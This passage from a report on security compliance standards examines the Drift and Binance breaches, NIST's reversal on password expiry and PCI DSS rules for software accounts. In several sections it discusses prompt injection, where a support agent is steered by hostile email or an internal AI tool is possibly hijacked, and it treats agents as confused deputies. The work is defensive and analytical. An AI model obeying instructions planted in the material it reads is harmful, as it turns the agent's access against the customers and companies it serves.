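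A regular access review would probably not have helped. Drift had promised to review "Personnel and services" with access to customer content, so its reviews were supposed to cover software as well as people. Twelve days passed between the first known theft and the revocation of the tokens, and a customer's quarterly review had about a 13% chance of falling within that period. Even then, the reviewer would have found an approved application using a valid token. A strict reviewer might still have asked whether a website chatbot needed to read every support case.

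The rule in Drift's contract most likely to be outdated is its password policy, which required upper case, lower case, a number and a special character. I found no evidence that the policy contributed to the breach, but nobody has explained how the attackers got into GitHub, so a badly chosen password may have let them in.

Although Drift was an AI product, the breach was ordinary credential theft on a large scale, and Drift's autonomy as an agent was irrelevant to it. If a fixed program that copied website enquiries into Salesforce every hour had held the same tokens, the attackers could have stolen them from the same place and run the same queries.

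### Five months of preparation at Binance

Binance traces its theft to June 2026, when an engineer on its wallet team downloaded an infected developer tool found through a search engine. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer worked on and with whom. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's report.

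In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. Someone posing as a project director at an invented company messaged the engineer on a recruitment site. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, the engineer had to download a coding test that contained malware.

On 20 October the attackers used the compromised computer and an internal AI tool to take over two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs payments from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes they had taken 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, then moved on to bitcoin and others. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

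Binance's *Security Incident Update*, posted on 30 October, reported no evidence that anyone had obtained a private key, the secret that authorises payments from a wallet. This suggests that Binance's own service signed the thieves' payments because the requests appeared to come from an authorised source. That would make the service a confused deputy, like the support agent that refunds a stranger, though it seems to have been conventional software.

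Existing rules cover most of these steps. The response in June was a control that worked, but too late to keep information from the attackers. Running a stranger's code on a computer with access to company systems was an ordinary security failure. Least privilege and segregation of duties both apply to a credential that can make a payment service sign away billions of dollars. Public accounts don't make clear whether Binance's controls for these risks failed or whether it applied them only to employees, and not to the scripts and services they use. In either case, a fixed hourly limit on how much the service could sign would have reduced the loss, just as a refund cap would for the support agent.

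*Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance rebuilt its systems after the theft and withdrew credentials linked to the affected engineers. Binance is also spending more on AI-enabled detection, The Jerusalem Post reported. The theft is weak evidence about any certificate Binance held, particularly if the certificate didn't cover the signing service and the AI tool.

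### How much the AI tool mattered

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, thinks the AI tool was the only new element of the Binance breach. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other steps: a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," Segal says. Segal also calls the breach the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what attackers can do with a victim's own AI tools.

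Cybore sells a system that detects suspicious activity during Zoom calls, so it has a commercial interest in fake interviews. But that gives Segal little reason to play down the AI tool, and the list fits Binance's account. Segal's advice is also mostly about ordinary security. Segal recommends that engineers run unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer they can delete afterwards. Segal also recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish staff who report a suspicious job interview, because an employee who was secretly looking for work has a reason to stay quiet. Segal does not claim that this happened at Binance.

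It is harder to judge what the AI tool contributed. Binance's account, as Constantin relays it, establishes that the attackers used the tool to reach the developers' systems, but not what the tool did. At least three explanations are possible, and each would point to a different failure:

- The attackers may have used the engineer's existing login to ask the tool for information or have it run commands the engineer could have run anyway. In that case the main failure was the compromised computer, and the tool saved them time.
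- The tool may have had wider permissions than the engineer. That would be an unapplied least-privilege rule, and FedRAMP's control on overprivileged software describes it almost exactly, though only for the highest class of service.
- The attackers may have used prompt injection on the tool while it was working for the two developers. The relevant rule would then be missing, since none of the three regimes specifically requires a test for it.

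Under the first two explanations, a fixed program with the same permissions, such as a remote administration script, would have served the attackers equally well. The third depends on software that takes instructions from the material it reads, so it alone would be a failure specific to an agent. The public evidence does not show that this kind of attack happened.

Even so, the tool may have made the theft possible. The attackers already controlled one engineer's computer but needed access to two wallet developers, and the tool helped them get it. If Binance publishes the tool's logs, auditors can use the case to decide which agent permissions to test. Until then, the case is a good reason for companies to list internal AI tools among their privileged accounts, but it is weak evidence for any particular rule about prompt injection.

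### Can companies tell agents from people?

Breach investigators need to know who or what took each action. Salesforce recorded the Drift chatbot's activity under the chatbot's own connection, so Google could tell Drift's customers to look for unusual behaviour by the user tied to that connection. The search would have been harder if Drift had worked through a sales manager's personal account.

Many companies may lack that separation for their agents. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish AI agents' activity from people's. The paper doesn't give the number of respondents, the survey dates or the name of a sponsor. The sponsor matters because a company that sells identity software would benefit from a high figure.

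The 68% figure also depends on which organisations answered. Koch and Wellbrock cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of respondents were at least experimenting with agents, so more than a third were not. If the Alliance's sample included companies with no agents, some of the 68% may have been describing a problem they did not yet have.

Evidence on how agents get their credentials is just as thin, because the figure from Otsuka and colleagues on shared API keys is also second-hand. Both findings fit what Coalfire saw among suppliers preparing for FedRAMP 20x. Confusion about agents' identities is probably common, but these surveys can't show whether it affects a third of companies or two thirds.

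Koch and Wellbrock recommend that a production agent have its own identity, explicit delegation, only the privileges it needs, auditable actions and credentials that the company can revoke. Drift's connection to Salesforce already had some of these features, because its activity was traceable and Salesloft and Salesforce could cut off its tokens in a day. This made the investigation and response easier, but it didn't stop the theft, because the thieves had taken over the chatbot's identity along with its tokens.

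## Password rules: how NIST reversed its advice and what happened next

Drift's contract terms of May 2024 required passwords to mix character types, although NIST had been advising against such rules for seven years. NIST had also been advising against making people change their passwords on a schedule, typically every 90 days. Scheduled changes are a good test case for stale rules because their purpose is clear, researchers have measured how well they work, and we know roughly when several standard-setters dropped them.

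### What NIST wrote in 2004

NIST published the first version of its guideline SP 800-63 in June 2004 for federal agencies, and other organisations could follow it voluntarily. *Electronic Authentication Guideline* (Burr, Dodson and Polk, 2006), a lightly corrected edition, lists no change to the appendix on passwords, which became the guideline's best-known part.

The appendix scores passwords in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. If a computer picks l characters at random from an alphabet of b symbols, the score is

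H = log₂(bˡ)

so eight random characters from a keyboard's 94 are worth about 52 bits. People don't choose at random, and for them Burr and colleagues offered a rule of thumb. The first character counts for 4 bits and the next seven for 2 bits each, which makes 18 for an eight-character password. Requiring capitals and non-alphabetic characters earns a bonus of 6 bits, and checking the password against a large dictionary earns up to 6 more, for a total of 30.

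An administrator who wanted a high score therefore had a reason to demand complexity. But Burr and colleagues expected people to meet such demands with the least effort, by capitalizing the first letter and putting punctuation at the end. They also warned that rules forcing passwords to look highly random would be "counterproductive", because people would write the passwords down and stick them to their monitors. They admitted that they had little data on the passwords people actually chose.

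The guideline contains no 90-day rule. Its second-lowest security level caps the chance of an attacker guessing a password at 1 in 16,384 over the password's whole life, so a shorter life helps only by allowing fewer guesses. In one worked example, a 30-bit password is used for two years on a system that locks an account for a day after six wrong guesses. The attacker gets 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 attempts in that time, but the cap allows about 65,000, so the user could have kept the same password for almost thirty years.

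Regular password changes are much older than the NIST guideline that many people remember as requiring them. By 2010, administrators had been expiring passwords for more than a quarter of a century. When cracking a password took months of computing, changing it every month or so looked like a sensible way to stay ahead of attackers. Reilly (2017), in *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong*, attributes a 90-day change to the guideline, as did much of the press that year. ISACA's *NIST's New Password Rule Book*, written for IT auditors, describes regular resets as part of NIST's earlier guidance.

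Burr later took the blame anyway, telling the Wall Street Journal in 2017, when he was 72 and retired, "Much of what I did I now regret." He had looked for data to base the advice on, found none, and was under pressure to finish, according to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*. He complained that people make only tiny edits when they have to change passwords on a schedule. Slashdot's *The Man Who Wrote the Password Rules Regrets Doing So* quotes the Journal's example of changing Pa55word!1 to Pa55word!2.

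### Guessing the new password from the old one

Researchers had measured those edits by the time Burr spoke. The usual argument for expiry is that a change locks out an attacker who has already captured the old password. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) tested whether it does.

The researchers obtained 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 defunct accounts at the University of North Carolina, where users had to pick a new password every three months. The accounts gave access to email and payroll, so their owners had some incentive to take care. The researchers first cracked as many passwords as they could, then kept the 7,752 accounts in which a cracked password was followed by at least one other, cracked or not.

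A program tried to guess a later password from one old password by making small, systematic edits, such as raising a digit by one, doubling an exclamation mark or moving a block of letters. The researchers trained the program on four fifths of the accounts to learn which edits to try first, then tested it on the remaining fifth.

In an offline attack, where the attacker holds a stolen file and can test unlimited guesses, the program found the later password for an average of 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each. In an online attack, where a login page allows only a few wrong guesses, it broke 17% of accounts with fewer than five guesses on average. With a hard limit of five guesses, it broke 13%. People also tended to repeat the same kind of edit, and the offline attack succeeded 63% of the time against those who had already made one.

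The sample leans towards weak passwords because the researchers had to crack one before they could include the account. Even if the attack had failed on every account they left out, the offline share would still be about 31%.

The attack worked best on the fifth of accounts with the weakest passwords, at 54%, and worst on the next fifth, at 22%, but it succeeded at least 40% of the time in each of the three strongest fifths. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who have worked hard on one good password don't want to do it again three months later, though they say this needs more testing. If they're right, requiring complex passwords made forced changes less effective, and a company that enforced both rules got less protection than their separate benefits added together.

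The evidence indicates that scheduled password changes don't reliably keep out someone who knows the old password, although expiry did stop this attack in 59% of the sampled accounts. The study did not establish that expiry makes people choose weaker passwords to begin with, because it included no comparable accounts without expiry.

### An attacker who has to guess

An attacker who doesn't have the old password must guess, and here the case for expiry is mostly arithmetic. Suppose the password is a random choice from N possibilities, and the attacker can make G guesses in a year without repeating any. If the password never changes, the chance of success is G/N. If the user changes it so that the year splits into k equal periods, the attacker has to start again each time, and the chance becomes

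1 − (1 − G/(kN))ᵏ

An attacker who makes 1,000 guesses a day at a password with a million possibilities makes 365,000 guesses a year. The table also includes a faster attacker who can try all million in a year.

| Password changes | 365,000 guesses a year | 1,000,000 guesses a year |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 36.5% | 100% |
| Every three months | 31.8% | 68.4% |
| Every day | 30.6% | 63.3% |

Changing the password quarterly lowers the slower attacker's chance of success by less than five percentage points, and changing it daily barely improves on that. The gain is largest against an attacker just fast enough to finish the list, but it never exceeds 37 points. Adding one random lower-case letter to the password would cut the slower attacker's chance from 36.5% to 1.4%, even with no scheduled changes.

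These numbers make expiry look more effective than it is, because people don't choose passwords at random. An attacker tries the most popular passwords first, and every forced change gives the user another chance to pick one.

### Three versions of the rule

In June 2017 NIST reversed its advice on passwords. Its new text largely followed British government guidance from 2015, according to the security blog Bentham's Gaze. The current edition, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (July 2025), went further. NIST uses "should not" for a recommendation and "shall not" for a prohibition.

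| Subject | 2004 | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required mix of characters | Earns 6 bits | Should not | Shall not |
| Scheduled changes | No fixed interval; examples use two and ten years | Should not | Shall not |
| Evidence of theft | Revoke within 72 hours, from the second level up | Shall force a change | Shall force a change |
| Minimum length | Depends on the target score | 8 characters | 15, or 8 with a second factor |
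| Common passwords | A dictionary check earns up to 6 bits | Shall reject | Shall reject |

NIST explained its reasoning against scheduled password changes in its published answers to questions about the 2017 text, *NIST Special Publication 800-63*. Users often make common edits to their old password, and an attacker who has that password can try the same edits, so a scheduled change creates "a false sense of security". A change is justified when there is evidence of theft, but it should still be rare so that people are less tempted to choose a weak password they expect to replace soon.

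The last two rows matter as much as the repeals. NIST dropped two demands on the user and gave more work to the system, which must check each new password against a list of common and stolen ones and limit wrong guesses. A company that only dropped the old demands would follow only half of the advice. Secure Ideas (2018), a firm that tests clients' security, wrote that when it marked clients down for weak password policies, they often replied that NIST no longer required complex passwords. The firm thought many of them had misread the guideline. So auditors sometimes had a good reason to be slow to accept a client's claim that NIST had dropped a rule.

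### How the 90-day rule outlived the evidence

The gap between evidence and repeal is the counterpart of standards lag. It starts when someone shows that a rule does little, and ends when the bodies that enforce the rule withdraw it. Counting from October 2010, when Zhang and colleagues presented their results:

| Step | Date | Time since the study |
|---|---|---|
| NIST advises against scheduled changes | June 2017 | 6 years 8 months |
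| Germany's information security agency, the BSI, drops them from its advice | 2020 | About 10 years |
| A payment card rule that still offers 90-day changes as one option takes effect | 31 March 2025 | 14 years 5 months |
| NIST prohibits scheduled changes | July 2025 | 14 years 9 months |

None of these steps forced ordinary companies to stop requiring regular password changes. NIST's guideline binds federal agencies, and the BSI only withdrew a recommendation. A private company's 90-day rule is usually written into its own policy, a contract, or the list of controls it shows its SOC 2 auditor, and someone has to remove it. That person gets the blame if a breach follows, whereas keeping the rule takes a few minutes of everyone's time at each password change.

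Many companies kept the old rules. *Please do not use !?_ or your License Plate Number* (Gerlitz, Häring and Smith) surveyed 83 German companies and examined 64 of their password policies, many of which still required regular changes and several types of character. *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues, 2023) tracked the effect of the BSI's decision by surveying 52 companies after eight months, 63 after two years and 80 after three. With samples that small, any figure near 50% has a margin of error of 11 to 14 percentage points. The companies were also all German, so "many" is about as precise as the evidence gets for companies in general.

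Password expiry persisted partly because people were misinformed about NIST's advice. In *Clarify recommendations about password expiration* (September 2024), Hickford told NIST that many security professionals he had worked with still believed it recommended expiry, and asked it to add "Passwords SHALL NOT expire". NIST kept its prohibition on periodic changes in the final text but did not add that sentence. Four months after Hickford's request, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum were still explaining, in *Why the "Change Your Password Day" is Outdated* (2025), that an annual media campaign for password changes made no sense for people with so many accounts.

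### The payment card version

The password-change rule in PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, was only partly repealed. The old rule was unconditional: "Change user passwords/passphrases at least once every 90 days", as given by Cloudaware, a compliance-software vendor.

In version 4, the 90-day rule applies only where users log in with a password and no second factor, such as a code from a phone, according to the PCI Security Standards Council. Even there, a company can avoid the 90-day change by continuously analysing the security of its accounts and adjusting access in real time. The council already requires a second factor for all access to the systems that hold card data, so the rule mainly affects connected systems outside that zone, according to the council's answer on single-factor passwords. Service providers face a matching rule for their customers'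 passwords, which took effect in March 2025.

A provider that has promised to follow both standards would now break NIST's rule if it forced customers to change passwords every 90 days to satisfy the card standard. It can avoid the conflict by adding a second factor or by analysing accounts, and either would probably protect customers better than the forced change. The new wording is clever because it lets companies drop an unpopular rule by installing a stronger control, which gives them a reason to improve security.

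The council also stated the rule's purpose, reproduced in WithPCI, an unofficial copy of the standard: "An undetected compromised password/passphrase cannot be used indefinitely." This aim is reasonable, and anyone can test a proposed substitute against it. But it is modest, because a thief who steals a password at a random moment in a 90-day cycle has it for 45 days on average and can then try obvious edits to guess the next one.

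### Whose time the rule wasted

Forced password changes clearly waste time, and a company could use its help-desk records to measure how much. It is much less clear that they took effort away from more serious security work.

Suppose a hypothetical company of 1,000 people makes everyone change passwords four times a year. If each change takes five minutes and one in fifty leads to a fifteen-minute call to the help desk, employees lose about 333 hours a year and the help desk spends 20 hours on calls. Abolishing the rule would save that time, but most of it would be spread across the company at about twenty minutes per employee. Most of those employees, such as salespeople and clerks, would not use the time to limit what an AI support agent can do with a customer database.

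Password expiry probably takes little of the security team's own time. The team sets the interval once, exports a screenshot for the auditor each year and deals with a few exceptions. If this takes ten hours a year, that might be enough time to put a cap on the agent's refunds, but nobody knows whether the team would have used the hours that way.

An outdated rule could do more damage by making people feel safe. A manager who believes that quarterly changes have solved the problem of stolen passwords may delay introducing a second factor for another year. A count of hours would not include this diversion of effort. After the BSI reversed its advice, some companies dropped the rule and others kept it. A researcher could look for diversion by comparing what the two groups' security teams did next, though companies that act quickly on new advice may simply be better run.

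### What changes when a machine holds the secret

NIST's *Strength of Passwords* starts from the point that people have a limited ability to memorise complex, arbitrary secrets. Scheduled password changes fail because of this human limit, so the evidence against them doesn't show that replacing credentials on a schedule is pointless in general. A program doesn't have to memorise anything and can generate a long random key unrelated to the previous one. The editing attack that broke 41% of accounts wouldn't work against such a key.

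How often a password should be changed depends on what it is used for. Schneier (2010), in *Changing Passwords*, advised keeping the same password for an encrypted file for as long as the file exists, unless there is reason to suspect a theft.

NIST has never treated all secrets alike. Under the 2004 guideline, a provider whose credentials expired automatically within 72 hours did not need a separate way to revoke them. The 2025 edition forbids scheduled password changes but recommends that login sessions at its middle assurance level end after 24 hours, or after one hour without activity. These two positions are consistent because a computer generates the secret behind a session, and the user can get a new one by logging in again, without having to make one up.

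For an agent's API key or OAuth token, then, a short life does limit the damage from theft. If the theft happens at a random moment, the stolen copy works for half the credential's life on average:

| Credential replaced every | Average time a stolen copy works |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days |
| 24 hours | 12 hours |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes |

The thieves who took Drift's tokens copied data for ten days. Replacing the tokens every 90 days would have had about an 11% chance of interrupting them. Daily replacement would have interrupted them every day, but only if they couldn't get the new tokens. A thief who also has the refresh token, or who can still reach where the company stores its keys, can collect the next one, much as someone who knows an old password can guess that the new one is Pa55word!2. A theft that takes only minutes may be over before even an hourly replacement.

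So copying either password rule to agents would be a mistake. Under the old rule, a company would replace the support agent's key every 90 days and pass the check, but a thief would still have six weeks of access. Compliance software such as Cloudaware already encourages this by linking the payment card rule on users' passwords to checks that companies rotate their Amazon cloud access keys. Rotating those keys is sensible, but administrators chose the 90-day interval for people.

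The new rule would do more harm, because an engineer who has heard that NIST now prohibits scheduled changes might leave an API key in place for years and cite the guideline in defence. Coalfire found keys left in place that long in its FedRAMP work. But NIST's prohibition covers passwords that people choose. The 2004 guideline was explicitly about human users, and NIST's *Change Log* notes that the 2017 change of title was meant to leave room for device and machine-to-machine authentication in later revisions. *Extending NIST's SP 800-63 for Device Identity* (2024) was still proposing how to add devices.

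Short-lived tokens don't prevent prompt injection, which needs no stolen credential. To assess the risk of theft, an auditor can set aside the 90-day figure and ask the subscription company how long a stolen copy of the agent's credential would keep working and whether the thief could get its replacement.

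## The payment card standard: rules for software accounts and tests of its assessors

A company that takes card payments has much less freedom to choose its controls than one preparing for a SOC 2 or ISO 27001 audit. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is the closest of these regimes to a true checklist, with hundreds of detailed requirements, of which the 90-day password rule is one small example. Because the requirements are so specific, two groups of researchers could check whether scanning companies catch violations, and what can still go wrong at a company that follows all of them.

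### A checklist enforced by contract

Visa led the first version of the payment card standard in 2004, and five card brands founded the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) in 2006 to maintain it. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) counts 851 separate controls in version 3.2, from 2016.

No US federal law requires compliance, but a merchant must satisfy the bank that handles its card payments or risk losing its account. The banks have a similar duty to the card brands. An assessor told Stevens and colleagues that penalties are common. Fines run from $5,000 to $100,000 a month until the company fixes the problem.

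Larger merchants face closer checks. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) describes the usual levels. A merchant with more than six million card transactions a year needs an on-site audit, and a merchant with one to six million may need one too. The great majority of merchants are smaller, and they only answer a questionnaire and pass a remote security scan each quarter.

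### Rules for accounts that only software uses

Version 4.0 came out in March 2022 with new requirements for "application and system accounts". HALOCK's *How Does PCI DSS 4.0.1 Tackle Service Account Vulnerabilities* defines these as accounts that run processes or perform tasks and that an individual doesn't typically use. If the support agent has its own account, that account fits the definition.

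| Rule | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 7.2.5 | Give each account the least privilege it needs to operate, and let only the systems that need the account use it |
| 7.2.5.1 | Review the access periodically, correct anything inappropriate and have management confirm the result |
| 8.6.1 | Stop people logging in as the account except in approved, temporary cases, and trace every action in those cases to a person |
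| 8.6.2 | Keep passwords out of program code if a person could log in with them |
| 8.6.3 | Change passwords periodically, and match their complexity to how often they change |

These rules were only "best practice" until 31 March 2025, so companies had three years to comply, the same as for the 2022 edition of ISO 27001. A company with a yearly assessment on 30 March could pass in 2025 without meeting them and first be assessed against them in March 2026, four years after publication. The delay before publication is harder to measure because the risk has no clear starting date, but PCI DSS was already more than seventeen years old when the rules were published.

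The three-year grace period was reasonable for passwords written into code. A bank running decades-old programs may have to search millions of lines for a password and then change every system that relies on it. Companies got the same three years to review their software accounts, though listing those accounts takes much less time.

### What the rules do for the support agent

PCI DSS covers systems that store, process or transmit card data. The subscription company's agent would fall under the standard if a customer pasted a full card number into a complaint, even though the agent issues refunds by sending the payment processor a reference code instead of the card number.

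If the rules apply, the reviewer must check that the agent's access "remains appropriate for the function being performed", according to the text reproduced in WithPCI's *7.2.5.1 All access by application and system accounts*. That test suits software better than checking a list of current employees, which wouldn't satisfy the rule. The company sets the frequency of reviews through its own risk analysis. Laudermilk's *Including AI Risks Within Your Targeted Risk Analysis*, a set of slides on the council's site, advises companies to identify their AI agents in that analysis. Reviews of the agent's token might be monthly at a company that had thought hard about hostile email and yearly at one that hadn't.

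The least-privilege rule has the same weakness as FedRAMP's. WithPCI's *7.2.5 All application and system accounts and related access privileges* limits privileges to those necessary for the "operability of the system or application", so the company could again argue that its agent needs the whole database.

Rule 8.6.1 covers people who log in to a system account. Every action they take must be "attributable to an individual user", according to WithPCI. This makes sense if software running on its own does only what its programmers intended. But an attacker can steer an AI agent by email and get much of the benefit of logging in to its account. The rule doesn't apply in that case because nobody has logged in.

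The ban on passwords in code is narrow too. WithPCI's *8.6.2 Passwords/passphrases for any application and system accounts* limits it to accounts that allow interactive login. A programmer could paste the agent's API key into a script without breaking this particular rule, provided nobody could use the key to log in as a person does. A thief could still use the key to fetch records.

None of the five rules requires testing how the agent behaves. They address the questions about permissions and review better than SOC 2's criteria do, but they are no better at addressing the hostile email.

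### The council's advice on AI

The current version of PCI DSS, 4.0.1 from June 2024, has rules on software accounts that apply to any software, including AI agents. It doesn't mention AI by name, as jcmunera, a former PCI assessor, notes in *AI in Payment Environments*. Revilla, in *PCI DSS and the AI Agent Era*, complains that this version "has nothing to say" about agents that read messages and query databases, which is a fair description of its wording but understates what it covers.

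The council has put its advice on agents in separate documents. PCI SSC's *AI Principles*, published in September 2025, use "must" only once, in requiring an AI system to meet whatever PCI requirements apply to it. The rest is guidance, and much of it closely fits the support agent. An AI system should have its own credentials, which staff can track and revoke. Companies should log its actions and, where possible, the prompts and reasoning behind them. One human should be responsible for it, and somebody should be able to switch it off. The principles name prompt injection and warn that the public will try to make a chatbot reveal details about other users. They also advise companies to treat the AI as a possible "malicious insider" when planning for incidents, advice that fits a confused deputy fairly well.

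A fuller document, *Security Considerations for AI Systems*, followed in October 2026. Malone calls it an information supplement in the council's announcement, *Just Published*. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* that the document's recommendations are advisory and that existing PCI requirements take precedence.

The supplement advises against combining access to sensitive data, the ability to communicate externally and unrestricted input from untrusted sources in one AI system. The support agent has all three. Where a job needs all three, the council recommends splitting it among agents with different permissions. The subscription company could have one agent read the complaint and fill in a fixed form with the sender's account number and a type of request, and have a second agent act on the form without seeing the email. The form would have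 to be narrow, because a free-text summary from the first agent might carry hidden instructions to the second.

The supplement also recommends keeping an inventory of AI systems and, before most other testing, checking whether attackers can get past the restrictions. An agent with access to unencrypted card data should need explicit human approval for any action involving that data. As an alternative for other work, the council describes monitoring agents, limiting them to permitted actions, and having shutdown triggers and a way to reverse changes. Human approval has limits, because people who approve hundreds of sensible refunds may stop reading the requests. The supplement also warns against trusting AI output too much.

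This is better advice on agents than the AICPA's draft topics appear to offer, because it covers permissions as well as prompts. But companies don't have to follow it, so the lag for prompt injection is still growing under PCI DSS too. If the council made the advice a rule in October 2027 and again allowed three years, companies would not have to comply until October 2030, eight years after Willison's post.

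### Thirty-five flaws in a fake shop

A binding rule helps only if someone checks compliance competently. Assessors certified the US retailer Target in September 2013, shortly before a breach exposed 40 million payment cards. One breach is weak evidence about a standard, so Rahaman and colleagues set up an experiment.

The researchers used OpenCart, free software that real merchants use, to build an online shop with 35 planted flaws, such as a database without a password and card numbers stored unencrypted. A remote scanner could in principle detect 29 of them, and a merchant would have to fix 26 of those to pass. They then ordered scans from six companies like any other customer. After each company's first scan, they made only the repairs the company required, until it certified the shop.

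The council had approved four of the six companies. Two of those four used the same scanning engine and charged very different prices for it.

| Scanner | Price | Approved? | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 (72%) | 7 |
| 1 and 4 (same engine) | $2,995 and $495 a year | Yes | 17 (59%) | 18 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 (55%) | 15 |
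| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 (55%) | 20 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 (24%) | 25 |

Missed flaws explain only part of the last column. All six scanners detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, which the council's guidelines treat as an automatic failure, but only two failed the shop for it. According to the body of the paper, five of the six broke the guidelines by passing flaws they had found (none of the six fully complied, according to the abstract). All six certified a shop that sent login details unencrypted.

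The result most relevant to agents concerns SQL injection, the older attack after which Willison named prompt injection. The researchers planted a SQL injection flaw in each of two login pages. The scanners each sent between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, and none found either flaw, even though SQL injection is well understood and the guidelines required scanners to look for it. A rule requiring tests for prompt injection could just as easily produce scans that find nothing and certificates that look reassuring.

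The best scanner also reported an SQL injection flaw that did not exist. A harmless page for switching currencies had triggered the false alarm, and the researchers had to rewrite the page to get their certificate. This is a small but clear case of a compliance check taking up a programmer's time for no security benefit.

### 1,203 real shops

The researchers then wrote their own scanner and, in May 2019, ran it on 1,203 live sites that took card payments. It checked for only 17 of the 29 flaws, to avoid disrupting the sites' business. Even so, 1,031 sites (86%) had at least one violation that should have made them non-compliant.

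Much of that figure comes from one flaw, found on 760 sites (63%), which loaded scripts from other companies without checking whether anyone had altered them. A tampered script can steal card numbers as customers type them. At least two of the serious violations appeared on 520 sites (43%), so at least that many sites had one besides the missing script check. On 169 sites, sensitive information could travel unencrypted.

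Because banks require shops to pass their scans, the researchers assumed that these shops had passed, but they could not confirm this for each site. The scans may have missed the violations, or the banks may not have read the reports. The study also has no comparison group of similar shops outside PCI DSS, so it can't show whether the standard made these sites safer.

Questionnaires don't fill the gap. Rahaman and colleagues found that a scanner could verify the answers to 31 of the 340 questions for merchants that store or process card data. The other answers depend largely on the merchant's honesty and competence. Scanning companies also have a reason to be lenient, since merchants choose and pay them, much as suppliers choose and pay the accountants who perform weak SOC 2 audits.

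The council passed the paper to the companies that run its test sites for approving scanners, and told the researchers that it keeps changing those sites so that scanners can't be tuned to them. It also warns or removes scanning companies after customers complain, but a merchant has little reason to complain when a scanner wrongly passes it.

### What remains wrong under perfect compliance

Stevens and colleagues instead assumed that a company follows every rule to the letter. They examined PCI DSS, IRS Publication 1075 on protecting federal tax information, and CIP 007-6, a standard for the North American electric grid. At least three researchers independently read each document line by line and logged any passage that would leave a security problem if a company did exactly what it required. They dropped any problem they could not all agree on, then rated the rest by likelihood and severity.

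| Standard | Controls | Problems | Extremely high risk | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication 1075 | 309 | 81 | 2 | 13 | 32 | 34 |
| PCI DSS 3.2 | 851 | 46 | 0 | 8 | 22 | 16 |
| CIP 007-6 | 79 | 21 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 3 | 25 | 60 | 60 |

Four outside experts then checked 49 of the problems, mostly the more serious ones. They confirmed 36 from experience or from their own networks, thought 10 plausible and rejected three. The PCI expert confirmed 18 of 20. The grid expert confirmed only one of nine and called seven plausible, partly because other documents in the same family cover some of the gaps. Reading a standard literally and alone may therefore exaggerate its faults, but all four experts had seen auditors use these documents as line-by-line checklists.

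Most of the PCI problems were steps that the standard did not fully define. For instance, it required companies to fix weaknesses found in a simulated attack but gave no deadline. Some wording was also outdated. A rule on privileged access to card data mentioned only "CGI scripts", an old way of running programs on a web server, when "applications" would have covered later technologies too.

Publication 1075 had worse examples. It still required passwords to expire, which in the researchers' view left a compliant agency less secure than one free to set its own rule. It also limited people's access to tax data by "need to know" but set no equivalent limit for machines. The researchers rated that omission a low risk, at a time when few machines could choose what to look up. Nearly half of the publication's problems were in a section copied from older versions of NIST's control catalogue, which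 NIST had since updated twice.

The PCI council's working group told the researchers that the draft of version 4 already contained one of their recommendations, which was to extend the rules beyond the part of the network that holds card data. It said it was also considering their comments on ambiguous wording. The researchers contacted the tax authority nine times over three months and received only automated replies. The people who revise the grid standard promised to discuss the findings, but any new edition was years away. The organisations that catalogue software vulnerabilities declined to list flaws in a standard because a standard is not software.

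### Effort before the inspection

The assessor told the study's researchers that companies typically assign one or two full-time employees for 30 to 40 days before a PCI inspection, a total of 30 to 80 working days, to finish overdue repairs just in time. New York City's cyber team spent about four months preparing for a tax-data audit, with several technicians helping. These figures measure the time spent, but they don't show that it was wasted, since some of it went on real repairs.

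The grid expert's account comes closer to showing a rule that discourages security. The expert said most operators won't send their logs to a central system, where investigators could search them after an attack, because attackers might exploit the extra machine and an auditor could fine the operator over it. PCI DSS 3.2 created a milder version of this incentive. Assessors made certain extra checks only if a company had installed automated monitoring, so a company without it had fewer checks to fail. One expert's impression is thin support for a general claim, but the mechanism is believable. It could also apply to agents, since a company that logs its agent's reasoning gives an assessor more to criticise than one that doesn't.

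### Different repairs, and the case for a checklist

Rahaman and colleagues found sensible rules that scanners checked badly, while Stevens and colleagues found faults in the rules themselves. Better scanners would have caught the unencrypted logins, but they could not have fixed a rule that lacked a deadline. Stricter checking of Publication 1075 would have enforced its faulty password expiry rule more thoroughly. Anyone who wants a new rule on agents would do well to ask first who would check it and whether they could recognise a failure.

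Neither study is a good reason to abandon detailed rules. The fake shop experiment worked because PCI DSS is specific enough for researchers to plant a violation and know the right answer. To run the same test on FedRAMP's phrase "appropriately secure", researchers would first have to agree on what it means. PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026) similarly argues that AI standards become useful once broad aims turn into defined requirements, common tests and evidence.

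Rahaman and colleagues' data also offer weak evidence that specific rules raise the minimum level of security when somebody enforces them. The table compares how many scanners required each flaw to be fixed with how common that flaw was on live sites.

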